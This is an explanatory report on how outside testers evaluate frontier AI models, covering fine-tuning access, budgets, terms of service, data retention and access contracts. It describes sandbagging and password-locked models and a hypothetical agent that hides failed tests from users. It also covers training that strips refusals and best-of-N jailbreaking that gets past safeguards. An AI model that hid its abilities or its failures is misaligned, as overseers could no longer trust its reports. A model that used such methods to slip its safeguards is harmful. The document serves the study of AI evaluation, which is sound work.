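*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) addresses this weakness. If a model's hidden knowledge is easy to elicit, a method's success may be due more to the model than to the method. The paper therefore adds two stages of training that make the knowledge harder to elicit, one against prompting and one against further training. A good test model must also retain the knowledge, or a method could fail only because there was nothing left to find.

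*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses a password lock made with circuit breaking, which changes the model's internal representations as well as its answers. Its method for opening the lock compares the model's attention heads (parts that move information between positions in the text) when an ability is hidden and when more of it shows. The researchers produce the second state by writing the beginning of the model's answer, which recovers some of the ability. They can't use the password for this, because a tester who knew it wouldn't need the method.

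A customer of a fine-tuning service cannot intervene on attention heads. Charnock and colleagues cite *The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter and colleagues, among the evidence that methods that work inside the model can uncover dangerous capabilities that prompting misses. The case for white-box access is strongest where the lock on a model's capabilities resists ordinary training.

### OpenAI's attack on its own open model

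In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of two models called gpt-oss, so anyone could train them for any purpose. Before the release, the company did such training itself to estimate the worst that could happen. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe this work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker who had skilled engineers, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

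They trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, with the same reinforcement learning system that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models. They trained one version only to stop refusing. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its scores on general benchmarks. They trained other versions to be as capable as possible in biology, where the model could use a web browser, or in cybersecurity, where it trained on 264 hacking challenges.

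On a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model passed the experts' baseline of roughly 20%. The fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On OpenAI's own biology tests, it scored one point higher than a helpful-only version of o3 on one test and lower on the rest. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about the same as o3.

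The cybersecurity training raised scores on the hardest challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and none of the other methods tested added more than four percentage points. Without hints, no model succeeded in the simulated networks. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and misusing tools.

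Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gain to the browser and the removal of refusals. A model's score can rise a lot after fine-tuning because it has new tools or is more willing to answer, even if it knows little more than before. A tester can separate these effects by also scoring a version trained only to stop refusing, with and without the same tools, as OpenAI was able to do.

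According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even the trained model did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help towards creating a known threat. OpenAI did the training itself and ran the tests, some of them jointly with SecureBio. It asked outsiders to review its methods and results over several weeks rather than repeat the training, saying that few organisations outside the major AI companies have the necessary equipment and expertise. The reviewers' comments changed the final training process.

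The study also doesn't establish an upper limit on what an attacker could do with gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues note that their training data was fairly small and their tools simple, and that more pretraining on biology might have added knowledge. They also didn't give rival open models the same training, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with those. The comparison therefore probably overstated the risk gpt-oss added over existing open models, which makes their conclusion that the added risk was small more cautious.

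### What open weights allow

Once the weights were public, outsiders could try this without OpenAI's permission. Testers who have a model's weights can train all of them or only an add-on, write their own loss function, inspect activations and save every checkpoint. They can repeat the experiment years later on exactly the same model. If they use their own computers, nobody screens the training data. Commercial services can also offer more options for open models. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* lists both full training and LoRA.

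Money and skill still limit what testers of open-weight models can do. A university group is unlikely to match a seven-figure budget, though the password experiments suggest that bringing out an existing ability can be cheap. Teaching a new one usually costs far more. Testers of closed models can't train a model that the developer won't offer for training, even if they have a very large budget.

### Which models the public could tune in late 2026

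OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning in stages. OpenAI's *Deprecations* adds the October removals to the timetable.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can't start |
| July 2, 2026 | Organisations that haven't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can't train new ones |
| October 23, 2026 | Scheduled removal of fine-tuned o4-mini, GPT-4.1 nano and several older models |
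| January 6, 2027 | Remaining customers can't start new training |
| January 14, 2027 | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 shut down, along with their fine-tuned versions |

A new tester in December 2026 therefore can't use the service. An existing customer who trains GPT-4.1 on the last day will have about nine days to query the result, which leaves little time to check a surprising finding. The choice of models was already narrow. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a forum thread from May, one user complained that customers could use only GPT-4.1 models for supervised training and o4-mini for reinforcement learning. Those models date from April 2025, so the service could not have revealed anything hidden in GPT-5, let alone GPT-6.2 Astra.

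Google still offers tuning, but only on its cloud platform. The simpler Gemini API has had no tunable model since May 2025, according to Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API*. Newer models have been slow to become tunable on the cloud platform. In June 2026, a customer who could see only Gemini 2.5 models in the list of tunable models posted *Allowlist request* on Google's forum to ask for special access to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A month later, Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* used Gemini 3.5 Flash in its sample code, which suggests that customers could tune that model by then. It is unclear whether they can tune Gemini 4 Argon.

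### Screening

Studies cited by Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning can weaken refusals in both closed and open models. Developers therefore check both the customer's training data and the fine-tuned model. On Azure, Microsoft scans the training data and stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set level of severity. It then tests the finished model for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI tests finished models in 13 categories, including violence and advice on illegal acts, and blocks a model that fails too often in any of them.

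These checks are sensible for a product, but they make the service a poor substitute for a helpful-only model, which should fail them. Testers can measure only the tuned models that passed, and those may still refuse the biology or cybersecurity questions that matter most.

Screening can also disrupt harmless research. In the forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, users say that OpenAI rejected training files they considered harmless without explaining why, and one says a data set was blocked a month after they prepared it. These are only customers' accounts, but a tester whose file is rejected can't run the experiment, whatever the reason. Testers must also give the developer their training examples, so they should keep their private scoring questions out of the file.

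### What a fine-tuned score supports

Suppose a tester trains a model on 50 worked chemistry problems, and its score on 200 new problems rises from 40% to 70%. Treating the two scores as independent, the gain has a standard error of about five percentage points (√(0.4 × 0.6 / 200 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 0.047), so it is very unlikely to be luck. If the new problems don't repeat the old ones, 50 examples are probably too few to teach that much chemistry. The tester can reasonably conclude that the original model was more capable than its first score showed.

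The model may have failed to show that ability for an ordinary reason, such as putting its answers in the wrong format or refusing some of the problems. In Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, even training on the weak model's answers slightly improved scores on two of the four main tasks. A gain therefore isn't evidence that the model was underperforming on purpose. If the training used thousands of examples, the gain may not even be evidence of hidden ability, since the training could have taught the skill.

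If the score stays at 40%, the tester has learned much less. The model may not know the chemistry, or the examples may have been poor, the add-on too small, or the hidden ability too hard to bring out. With reinforcement learning, the model may never have produced a correct answer to reward. OpenAI's flat cybersecurity result is better evidence of a real limit because the company tried several methods with far more computing power and no outside screening.

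Models from different developers should be tested the same way before they are compared. Suppose model A scores 60% with prompting and 75% after fine-tuning, while model B scores 70% with prompting and its developer doesn't sell fine-tuning. Ranking A first would be unfair, because B might have reached 85% after fine-tuning on the same examples. The tester can compare the two prompted scores and separately report A's gain as evidence that prompting underestimated A, but that gain doesn't show how much prompting underestimated B.

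## How do rate limits, prices and credits narrow what a test can show?

Every answer from a developer's endpoint costs money, and the developer limits how much a customer can send in a minute and spend in a month. A tester who runs short of money or reaches these limits can ask fewer questions, repeat each one less often or stop the model sooner. Fewer questions or repeats make a score less certain. Stopping the model sooner often makes it look weaker than it is, and the published margin of error doesn't include this effect.

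### How much a small test leaves open

Suppose a model solves half of 200 tasks. The standard error of its score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points. If another model also scores about 50% on a separate set of 200 tasks, the two errors combine, and the gap between the models has a standard error of 5 points. A 95% margin is about twice that, so the tester knows the true gap only to within about 10 points either way. A model that scores 56% may be no better than one that scores 50%.

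Giving both models the same tasks reduces the error in the gap between their scores, because only the tasks that one solves and the other fails affect the gap. If 40 of the 200 tasks are like this, the standard error of the gap falls to about 3.2 points (√(0.2 / 200)) and the margin to about 6. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks, so further improvement is expensive. Repeating the same 200 tasks reduces the chance variation between runs, but those tasks may still happen to suit one of the models.

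Readers also need to check what a published margin means. Vals AI gives Fable 5.1's score on SRE Bench as 22.90% ± 2.60. The formula above gives a standard error of 2.6 points for 262 tasks, so the published margin is one standard error, and a 95% margin would be about twice as wide.

Detecting rare behaviour takes far more runs. If an agent deletes a user's files without permission in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing no deletions in 300 runs is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a tester who sees none can't be certain the rate is below 1%. At that rate, a million runs would produce about 10,000 deletions. In general, if a behaviour never appears in n runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 at that confidence level therefore takes about 30,000 runs without the behaviour, and the result applies only to situations like those tested.

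### From tokens per minute to days

The task suite in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has 228 tasks. If a tester runs each one six times and an average run uses two million tokens, the evaluation uses about 2.7 billion tokens. With a rate limit of two million tokens a minute, it takes about 23 hours. At a tenth of that rate, it takes 9.5 days, which would be most of the ten business days that METR had with Claude Opus 5.5.

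Limits on public endpoints are often higher than that. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists between one million and 40 million tokens a minute, depending on the customer's usage tier, so the same evaluation would take about 46 hours at the lowest limit and just over one hour at the highest. OpenAI automatically moves customers to higher tiers as they buy more credits.

Spending caps can be much more restrictive. An agent sends the whole conversation again at every step, so nearly all of its tokens are input. Developers charge less for the repeated part if they can reuse a stored copy, called a cache. For example, a two-million-token run might have 50,000 tokens of output, 150,000 of new input and 1.8 million of repeated input. Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra both cost $50 per million tokens for output, $10 for ordinary input, $12.50 for writing to the cache and $1 for reading from it. The run would cost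 about $6 with the cache and $22 without it, so all 1,368 runs would cost about $8,400 or $30,000.

Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists monthly spending caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000 for its three standard tiers. The lowest limits it gives for Fable are 500,000 input tokens and 100,000 output tokens a minute, not counting tokens read from the cache. At those limits, all 1,368 runs of the evaluation could finish in about 11 hours, but the $500 cap would stop it after 81 runs.

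Google limits some customers on its lowest paid tier to spending $10 in any ten minutes, with a billing cap of $250. To reach the highest tier, a customer has to pay $1,000 and wait 30 days from the first payment. Customers can request higher limits, but Google doesn't guarantee them. In the forum post *Rate Limit Increase for Academic Use*, a research team asked Google to raise its limit on queued tokens from 3 million to 1,000 million. The team wrote that it had a publishing deadline and had submitted the official form several times without a reply.

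Batch requests, which are queued, suit exams because the tester can send every question at once and wait for the answers. OpenAI charges half price for them. They are much less useful for testing agents, because each step an agent takes depends on the result of the one before.

Limits can also distort a score if the test software records a rejected request as a wrong answer. Anthropic's API returns the same type of error for a monthly cap as for a per-minute limit, but waiting a few seconds fixes only the per-minute one. Testers should log these errors separately and rerun the affected tasks.

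### Why small budgets understate capability

A long task may require an agent to read files, try something, notice a mistake and start again. If the tester's token limit ends the run halfway through, the agent usually scores zero, however well it was doing. This affects the longest tasks most. UK AISI uses a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model it tested completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens.

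A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The 65% figure is more relevant to someone trying to break into a network, because the attacker will know when an attempt has worked.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how larger token budgets affect benchmark results. The researchers, most of them at UK AISI, ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models on up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks. They raised the token budget well above the usual level and let the models submit new answers repeatedly. In half of the runs, the researchers told the models after each submission whether it was right.

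| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the starting budgets were generous. Success rates on these benchmarks rose by about 25% between one million and ten million tokens, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. A tester who could afford only one million tokens would have missed most of that increase.

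The two large gains should be read with some caution. The FrontierMath sample had only 12 tasks, so one task is worth more than eight points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a model got credit if any of its submissions was correct, and getting most of the benefit often took a dozen tries. A person who receives twelve answers to such a question doesn't know which one to believe. Without feedback, the models gained 8.3 points instead of 15.5.

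Newer models generally scored higher with large token budgets and solved harder tasks. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early as the budget grew, while the later ones mostly kept improving. A low token limit can therefore hide progress between generations, which is a serious problem for anyone using the scores to decide when a model has become dangerous.

More tokens don't always help, though. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that regularly used up its token budget on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but improved very little when given more. So reaching the limit doesn't prove that the limit caused the failure. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), success on Cybench rose with spending, but on a defensive security test Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score using about a tenth as many tokens as the DeepSeek runs.

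Testers can check for this without paying for extra runs. *Beyond Success Rate* recommends working out whether the agent in each completed run would have succeeded under a lower limit, which gives a curve of score against budget. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the score there is only a lower bound. A flat curve suggests that a larger budget wouldn't help, though different tools might.

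### What real tests cost

Artificial Analysis paid about $2,200 to run Humanity's Last Exam once with Fable 5, including the fallback's answers. That was the highest cost for any model it had tested, and more than a month's allowance on either of Anthropic's two lower tiers. A full run of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index cost $9,940 with Fable 5 and $4,970 with Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*.

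Long agent tests cost much more per task. Vals AI's RSI Index has just five tasks, in which models carry out AI research on their own. Running it cost $1,481 with Fable 5.1 and $1,886 with Claude Opus 5, or roughly $300 to $380 a task. Fable 5.1 scored 35.03% to Opus 5's 32.10% and led on four of the five tasks. But if each task were a coin toss between equally good models, Fable 5.1 would still lead on at least four about 19% of the time. More tasks would give a clearer answer, but each would add a similar cost per model.

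Paying people to attempt the tasks may cost more than the model's tokens. *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting…*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that leading models cost roughly 3% as much as a person on tasks as long as their time horizon. If such a task takes an expert 16 hours at $100 an hour, one human attempt costs $1,600, while eight runs of the model cost about $380. Staff time is also limited. METR warns that its limited capacity may lead it to measure some models late or skip them.

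### Free credits for researchers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all give researchers free API credits. OpenAI offers up to $1,000 through its Researcher Access Program. Anthropic's *How can I access the Claude API?* refers alignment researchers to the company's programme for safety and alignment research, and its *Expanding support for scientists* describes a larger programme for scientists. Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research* invites academics to apply for credits and higher rate limits, and lists safety evaluations among the subjects Google wants to support.

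| Scheme | Intended for | Amount | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Research organisations and non-profits | Up to $1,000, valid for 12 months | Public models only; OpenAI reviews applications every three months |
| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Safety and alignment researchers | No published amount | Public models only; monthly review |
| Anthropic AI for Science | Scientists using Claude in their research | Up to $50,000 per project | Biologists and chemists get Opus models, not Fable |
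| Gemini Academic Program | Academics | No published amount | Monthly review; Google can withdraw credits at its discretion |

Anthropic's credits of up to $50,000 are for people who use Claude to do science, so they may be of little help to people who want to test Claude. The earlier limit was $20,000 over six months. Under those earlier terms, Anthropic said that researchers who attack its safeguards would get no exemption from its usage policy. OpenAI's policies also still apply to the researchers it supports. Credits can pay for a larger sample, but they don't let testers see what the safeguards hide.

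At GPT-6 Astra's prices, a question with 500 tokens of input and 2,000 of output costs about 10 cents, so the $1,000 grant pays for about 9,500 answers, or 19,000 in batches, which is plenty for a multiple-choice exam. The same grant pays for only about 160 of the two-million-token agent runs described above. If the agent never misbehaved in those 160 runs, the true rate could still be almost 2%. OpenAI's *Compare models* lists a newer flagship model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so the grant would pay for slightly more tests of that model.

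The wait for credits may be a bigger problem than the amount. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* says successful applicants usually get their credits four to six weeks after the quarterly review, so someone who just misses a review could wait more than four months. Safeguards can change in less time than that. Fable 5's changed three times in its first two months. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* mentions thousands of applications a month.

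OpenAI is also giving 100,000 academics free access to ChatGPT through 2027 (Axios, *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access*, 2026). But a chat subscription is poorly suited to tests that need thousands of automated requests with fixed settings.

### When the tested company pays

OpenAI offers to pay all the outside assessors who test its models, in money, API credits or both, though some decline. Testers might go easy on a company that pays them, but OpenAI says that no payment ever depends on the results.

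That safeguard is important because a tester who finds something alarming gets the same fee as one who finds nothing. But it covers only the current job. The developer still chooses whom to invite next time, and a tester that relies on one developer for much of its income has a reason not to annoy it. Credits that a developer can withdraw at will create a similar dependence. These incentives are not evidence that any tester has softened a report.

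Refusing a developer's money makes a tester only partly independent. A tester who pays to use a public account depends on the developer for little more than the account, but still needs the developer's goodwill to test the next model before release. Refusing payment also favours organisations that can afford $10,000 for a set of benchmarks, and would exclude many university researchers. It seems better to accept credits and disclose them than to leave the test undone, provided the tester has other income and can publish an unwelcome result.

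Credits can bias a comparison even when everyone is honest, because a tester can spend them only on the sponsor's models. The sponsor's model may get a higher capability score than its rivals because it had a larger token budget. In a search for rare failures, extra runs make the sponsor's model look worse instead. If every model misbehaves in 1% of runs, a tester has a 95% chance of seeing the sponsor's model misbehave at least once in 300 runs, but only a 26% chance of seeing a rival do so in 30. The tester can avoid both biases by giving every model the same number of runs and the same token budget, even if some credits go unspent.

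## What may a tester with only a public account do?

A tester who can afford a good sample still has to follow the terms the developer sets for all customers. These terms seldom restrict ordinary benchmarks, but they are much more of a problem for a tester who wants to attack the safeguards, study how the service works or keep the test questions secret.

### What the terms forbid

Anthropic bans automated access in the consumer terms for its chat apps, unless the customer has an API key or explicit permission. A tester therefore can't use a script to send a thousand questions to the chat website. The API has separate terms, but it is only a partial substitute because by default it handles blocked requests differently from the apps. Someone who wants to know exactly what app users get may have to enter the questions by hand, which keeps the sample small.

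The same terms ban using the service to gain unauthorised access to any system, so a tester measuring hacking ability needs targets they own or have permission to attack.

Anthropic's commercial terms cover the API. Their main restrictions, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a website that records companies' terms, bar customers from building a competing product, training competing AI models, reverse engineering or duplicating the service, or helping anyone else do so. Anthropic's *Vertex Commercial Terms* (2024) had nearly the same wording, so these rules predate recent models. OpenAI similarly bans its business customers from reverse engineering its services and from using outputs to develop competing models, though a "Permitted Exception" allows some model building.

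Asking a model questions and scoring the answers doesn't seem to break any of these rules. Training a small model on Claude's answers, perhaps to use it as an automatic grader, is more likely to break them, depending on whether the small model "competes". The ban on reverse engineering is even vaguer. Comparing an endpoint's answers in June and August is probably allowed, but trying to reconstruct a hidden system prompt might not be. None of these restrictions mentions publishing scores, and companies such as Vals AI routinely publish them.

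For safety testing, the ban on harmful requests matters most. OpenAI's customers must follow its usage policies, and Anthropic applies its own policy to all traffic. A tester who wants to know how hard it is to get dangerous virology help from the public endpoint has to keep rewording the request until something works, as an attacker would. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, argue that the terms and enforcement methods companies use against misuse also discourage good-faith safety research. Some researchers fear that the company will suspend their accounts or take legal action. This fear can stop research even if companies rarely punish anyone, because a suspension could end an experiment halfway through and leave a whole laboratory without the model.

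Developers can also change what an account is technically able to do. Anthropic announced in *Made with Fable 5.1* that new API accounts could no longer edit earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the record of Claude's earlier thinking. Anthropic did this to stop distillation, but some tests of how a model reacts to an altered history need the same feature. Existing accounts kept it for the time being, so a tester who opened an account in August could run an experiment on Fable 5.1 that a tester who opened one in October couldn't repeat.

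### Secret questions and stored prompts

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it also set the condition that it would store every prompt and answer for 30 days. Business customers who had zero data retention had to turn on storage for at least one workspace, a part of the account with its own settings, to use Fable. According to Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a workspace*, the other workspaces keep zero retention and the change affects only new requests. Nothing changed for people who used the chat apps, which already stored conversations.

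The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, runs the ARC-AGI abstract reasoning tests. It tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set of tasks, which it does not publish but has to send to each developer's servers. It requires zero data retention from every provider. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the foundation declined to run this set on Fable 5 and said it would publish results if it could test without handing over the questions.

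A secret test works only while the models haven't seen it. Suppose a future model could solve 60 of 100 secret tasks without having seen them. If 20 random tasks leak into its training data and it memorises the answers, it will solve about eight more tasks, raising its score to about 68%. Nobody could tell from the score alone that the extra eight points came from memory. Deleting the stored prompts afterwards doesn't remove what a model has already learned from them.

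Zero retention reduces this risk, but ARC Prize still expects some leakage over time. It releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year and keeps web search off during tests, since a model's searches could leak the questions onto the web. It also compares scores on the secret tasks with scores on the published ones. Models have had more opportunity to learn the published tasks, so a narrowing gap between the two scores may mean the secret set has leaked. This check becomes less useful as models improve. A model that scores 98.5% on the secret tasks, as several now do on ARC-AGI-1, can score at most 1.5 points higher on the published ones, whether or not anything has leaked.

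Anthropic says it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission and never will. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* adds that staff can't read stored conversations by default. If an automated system flags a conversation, one of a small group of approved reviewers may read it, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

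ARC Prize had good reason to refuse, even though those controls probably made a leak from any one test unlikely. It would have had to trust controls it couldn't check, and an exception for one developer would have given the others grounds to question that developer's later scores or ask for the same exception.

### Why Anthropic wanted the data

Some attacks are hard to detect from a single request. Anthropic's example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. If each version has a 0.5% chance of working, 500 versions have a 92% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.92). A system that checks each request separately and keeps no record may find nothing remarkable in any of the 500, but one that stores requests for a month can detect the pattern. Anthropic's *Developing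 Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives stolen login details as another reason to keep requests, because the thief's requests may look suspicious only when compared with the real customer's usual traffic.

The argument for storing data is convincing, but storage is awkward for testers. Someone measuring safeguard strength also sends hundreds of variations on a dangerous prompt. A system is more likely to flag these than most other questions a tester might send, so a person is more likely to read them and Anthropic is more likely to keep them beyond 30 days.

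The argument also doesn't show that the developer itself has to hold the data. In September 2026, after complaints from banks and other regulated businesses, Anthropic announced a system that lets customers keep the stored prompts in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's software scans the prompts for misuse and sends any warnings to the customer's staff. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* reports that OpenAI introduced a similar policy a month earlier. A benchmark organisation could in principle use such a system to test a model without leaving a copy of its questions with the developer.

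Anthropic offered eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the new system was ready, and later extended the offer to Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits the offer to customers' "own internal business applications", a phrase that fits a public benchmark poorly, and doesn't mention evaluators. Anthropic can withdraw the offer at any time. For everyone else, 30-day storage was still the default in late November.

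ARC Prize eventually tested Fable 5, and its *Results* lists scores of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize requires zero data retention from every provider, so Anthropic presumably granted it, perhaps through the September offer. The table dates the scores June 9, Fable 5's release date, so it doesn't show when the test took place.

Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 have no score on ARC-AGI-3, the newest version of the benchmark, while Fable 5.2 has 97.72%. The missing scores may be unrelated to the 30-day storage rule, because Claude Opus 5.5 isn't subject to it and has no score either. But the rule clearly affected how soon results appeared. Claude Opus 5 launched in July without the rule, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) had verified scores for it as of launch day, including one on ARC-AGI-3.

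### Programmes for vetted users

A tester who keeps triggering the classifiers might try to get them relaxed through one of Anthropic's two programmes for vetted customers. The Cyber Verification Program is for defensive security work, and the Life Sciences Verification Program is for professional research and development in biology and medicine.

When Fable 5.1 came out, the cyber programme offered weaker cybersecurity safeguards only on some Opus and Sonnet models. The life sciences programme offered Mythos 5.1, but had only just enrolled its first participants, in partnership with the US government. Only some US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1. By November Anthropic had expanded both programmes, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations with "beneficial applications in cybersecurity or biomedical research" to apply for Mythos.

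Anthropic doesn't mention evaluators in its descriptions of either programme. A security firm that also tests models might qualify through its defensive work, but an organisation that only wants to publish a comparison of models fits neither description. Anthropic does explicitly make independent researchers eligible for another tool, a detector for watermarks in Claude's text that EU law requires it to provide.

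Ordinary customers can use Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, but its safeguards redirect exploit writing, penetration testing (trial attacks on a system) and scans of compiled programs to an Opus model. So a tester with a public account can measure how well Fable finds a flaw but not how well it exploits one. A tester with access to Mythos could measure both.

Mythos still isn't a helpful-only model. The life sciences programme leaves all safeguards outside biology in place, so a test that covered both biology and hacking might need approval from both programmes.

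### Proposals to protect good-faith testers

Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI companies offer researchers a legal safe harbour, which would be a promise not to sue over good-faith research, and a technical safe harbour, which would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. With their paper, they released an open letter asking companies for both.

In return, researchers would have to protect users' privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the company's business, according to the version on the website of the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University. Companies would have to honour the protection even when the research exposed them to criticism, because otherwise they could tolerate flattering tests and call the others abuse.

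A promise not to sue researchers is easier for a developer to keep than a promise not to suspend their accounts. The developer can decide whether to sue after learning who the researcher was, what they did and whether they reported it. It often has to decide whether to suspend an account while requests are still arriving, and an attacker can claim to be a researcher. Registering testers in advance could reduce this problem, but the developer would then again be choosing who may test its models. A promise not to sue is still worth having by itself, although it wouldn't prevent a suspension from interrupting an experiment.

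A safe harbour would not give testers deeper access, so it would do little to help those who want to measure the capabilities that safeguards hide.

A larger group took up the idea in March 2025. *Position: In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) called for AI companies to run disclosure programmes modelled on bug bounties, in which software companies pay outsiders who report security holes. The programmes would cover a broad range of flaws and include a legal safe harbour. The paper also called for shared infrastructure to pass each report to everyone it might affect. This matters because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. If a tester tells only the first company, the rest stay exposed, but publishing the jailbreak to warn them also reveals it to attackers.

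The 34 authors included specialists in law, security and policy as well as machine learning. HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programmes, supported the proposal in Cohen and Sherrets's *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*.

OpenAI has adopted something like this for ordinary software flaws. Its November 2025 policy (OpenAI, 2025) lets outsiders report security holes in its products, such as a flaw that lets strangers read other customers' files. The company aims to acknowledge each report within three business days. It credits people who ask to be named, may pay a reward, and lists some confirmed flaws in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. But the policy excludes jailbreaks, such as a prompt that could get GPT-6 Astra to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, as well as hallucinations and other failures of the model's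 behaviour. OpenAI asks people to report these through separate channels.

The policy also asks people not to publish a flaw until OpenAI has fixed it or reduced the danger enough. This is normal in software security, where a patch usually closes a specific hole. The rule would be harder to apply to jailbreaks, because a developer can block one wording without blocking others, and a tester who had to wait for a complete fix might never get to publish.

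## What do access agreements say about scope and publication?

A tester who wants a model before its release, or a version that doesn't refuse, usually has to sign a contract with the developer. The contract can let the developer control both the access a tester gets and what the tester publishes. Outsiders rarely see these contracts, and OpenAI's standard wording makes the terms themselves confidential, but the company published excerpts in November 2025.

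### What OpenAI's contracts restrict

OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, and they seem to come from at least two agreements. One calls the tester a "Supplier" who performs services for OpenAI, and the other refers to a "Researcher".

In the supplier agreement, confidential information includes nearly everything the tester learns about OpenAI's business and technology. It also includes the tester's own work product, the outputs of any unreleased model, and anything the tester created or discovered by using such a model. A benchmark score for an unreleased model is therefore confidential even if the tester wrote every question. The tester can use its work for research or teaching if the use is noncommercial and reveals nothing confidential without written permission. OpenAI must also approve each publication in writing.

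OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and to check facts. Competitors can learn from a single score that an unreleased model exists and roughly how good it is, and long extracts from its chain of thought could help them train their own models.

The researcher agreement is more generous and lets researchers publish non-commercial findings without approval if they come from a version that OpenAI has made generally available. Everything else stays confidential for two years after OpenAI discloses it, except trade secrets, which stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. Researchers can also disclose what the law requires, but they must try to limit the disclosure.

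Two years is a long time to keep a finding about an AI model confidential. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, on November 4, 2025. Under a two-year clause, what METR learned that day would stay confidential until November 2027, but OpenAI was already releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. By the time confidentiality ends, the finding will mostly interest people who study how models developed. OpenAI could also argue that details of its training methods are trade secrets, in which case the two-year limit would not apply to them.

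### One finding from four versions

Suppose a tester gives a model the same coding task 200 times, and the model hides a failed test from the user in 12 of the runs. Whether the tester can publish that 6% rate depends on which version of the model they tested.

| Version that hid the failed test | Researcher agreement | Supplier agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint that OpenAI never released | Needs written approval for two years, or longer if it is a trade secret | Needs written approval |
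| Helpful-only model | Needs written approval for two years, or longer if it is a trade secret | Needs written approval |
| Final version, tested before launch, with results published after it | Free to publish | Needs written approval |
| Released model, tested independently through a public account | Free to publish | Free to publish, since the work falls outside the contract |

The researcher's freedom to publish results from the final version is less secure than the clause suggests. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that results from before deployment require its approval. The clause goes by which version was tested, but OpenAI's statement would also cover tests of the final version run before launch. A cautious tester would repeat the 200 runs at the public endpoint after launch and publish those results instead.

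Repeating the test on the released model doesn't help if only the early checkpoint behaved badly. Suppose the released model hides the failed test in 2 of 200 runs. The tester can publish that 1% rate but needs approval to reveal that the early checkpoint's rate was 6%. Readers would want to know about the drop, because further training may have fixed the problem or made the model better at noticing tests. Testers also can't use the public endpoint to reproduce a finding about dangerous biology from a helpful-only model if the released model refuses the questions. The approval rule therefore applies mostly to findings that require special access.

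### What companies told the Future of Life Institute

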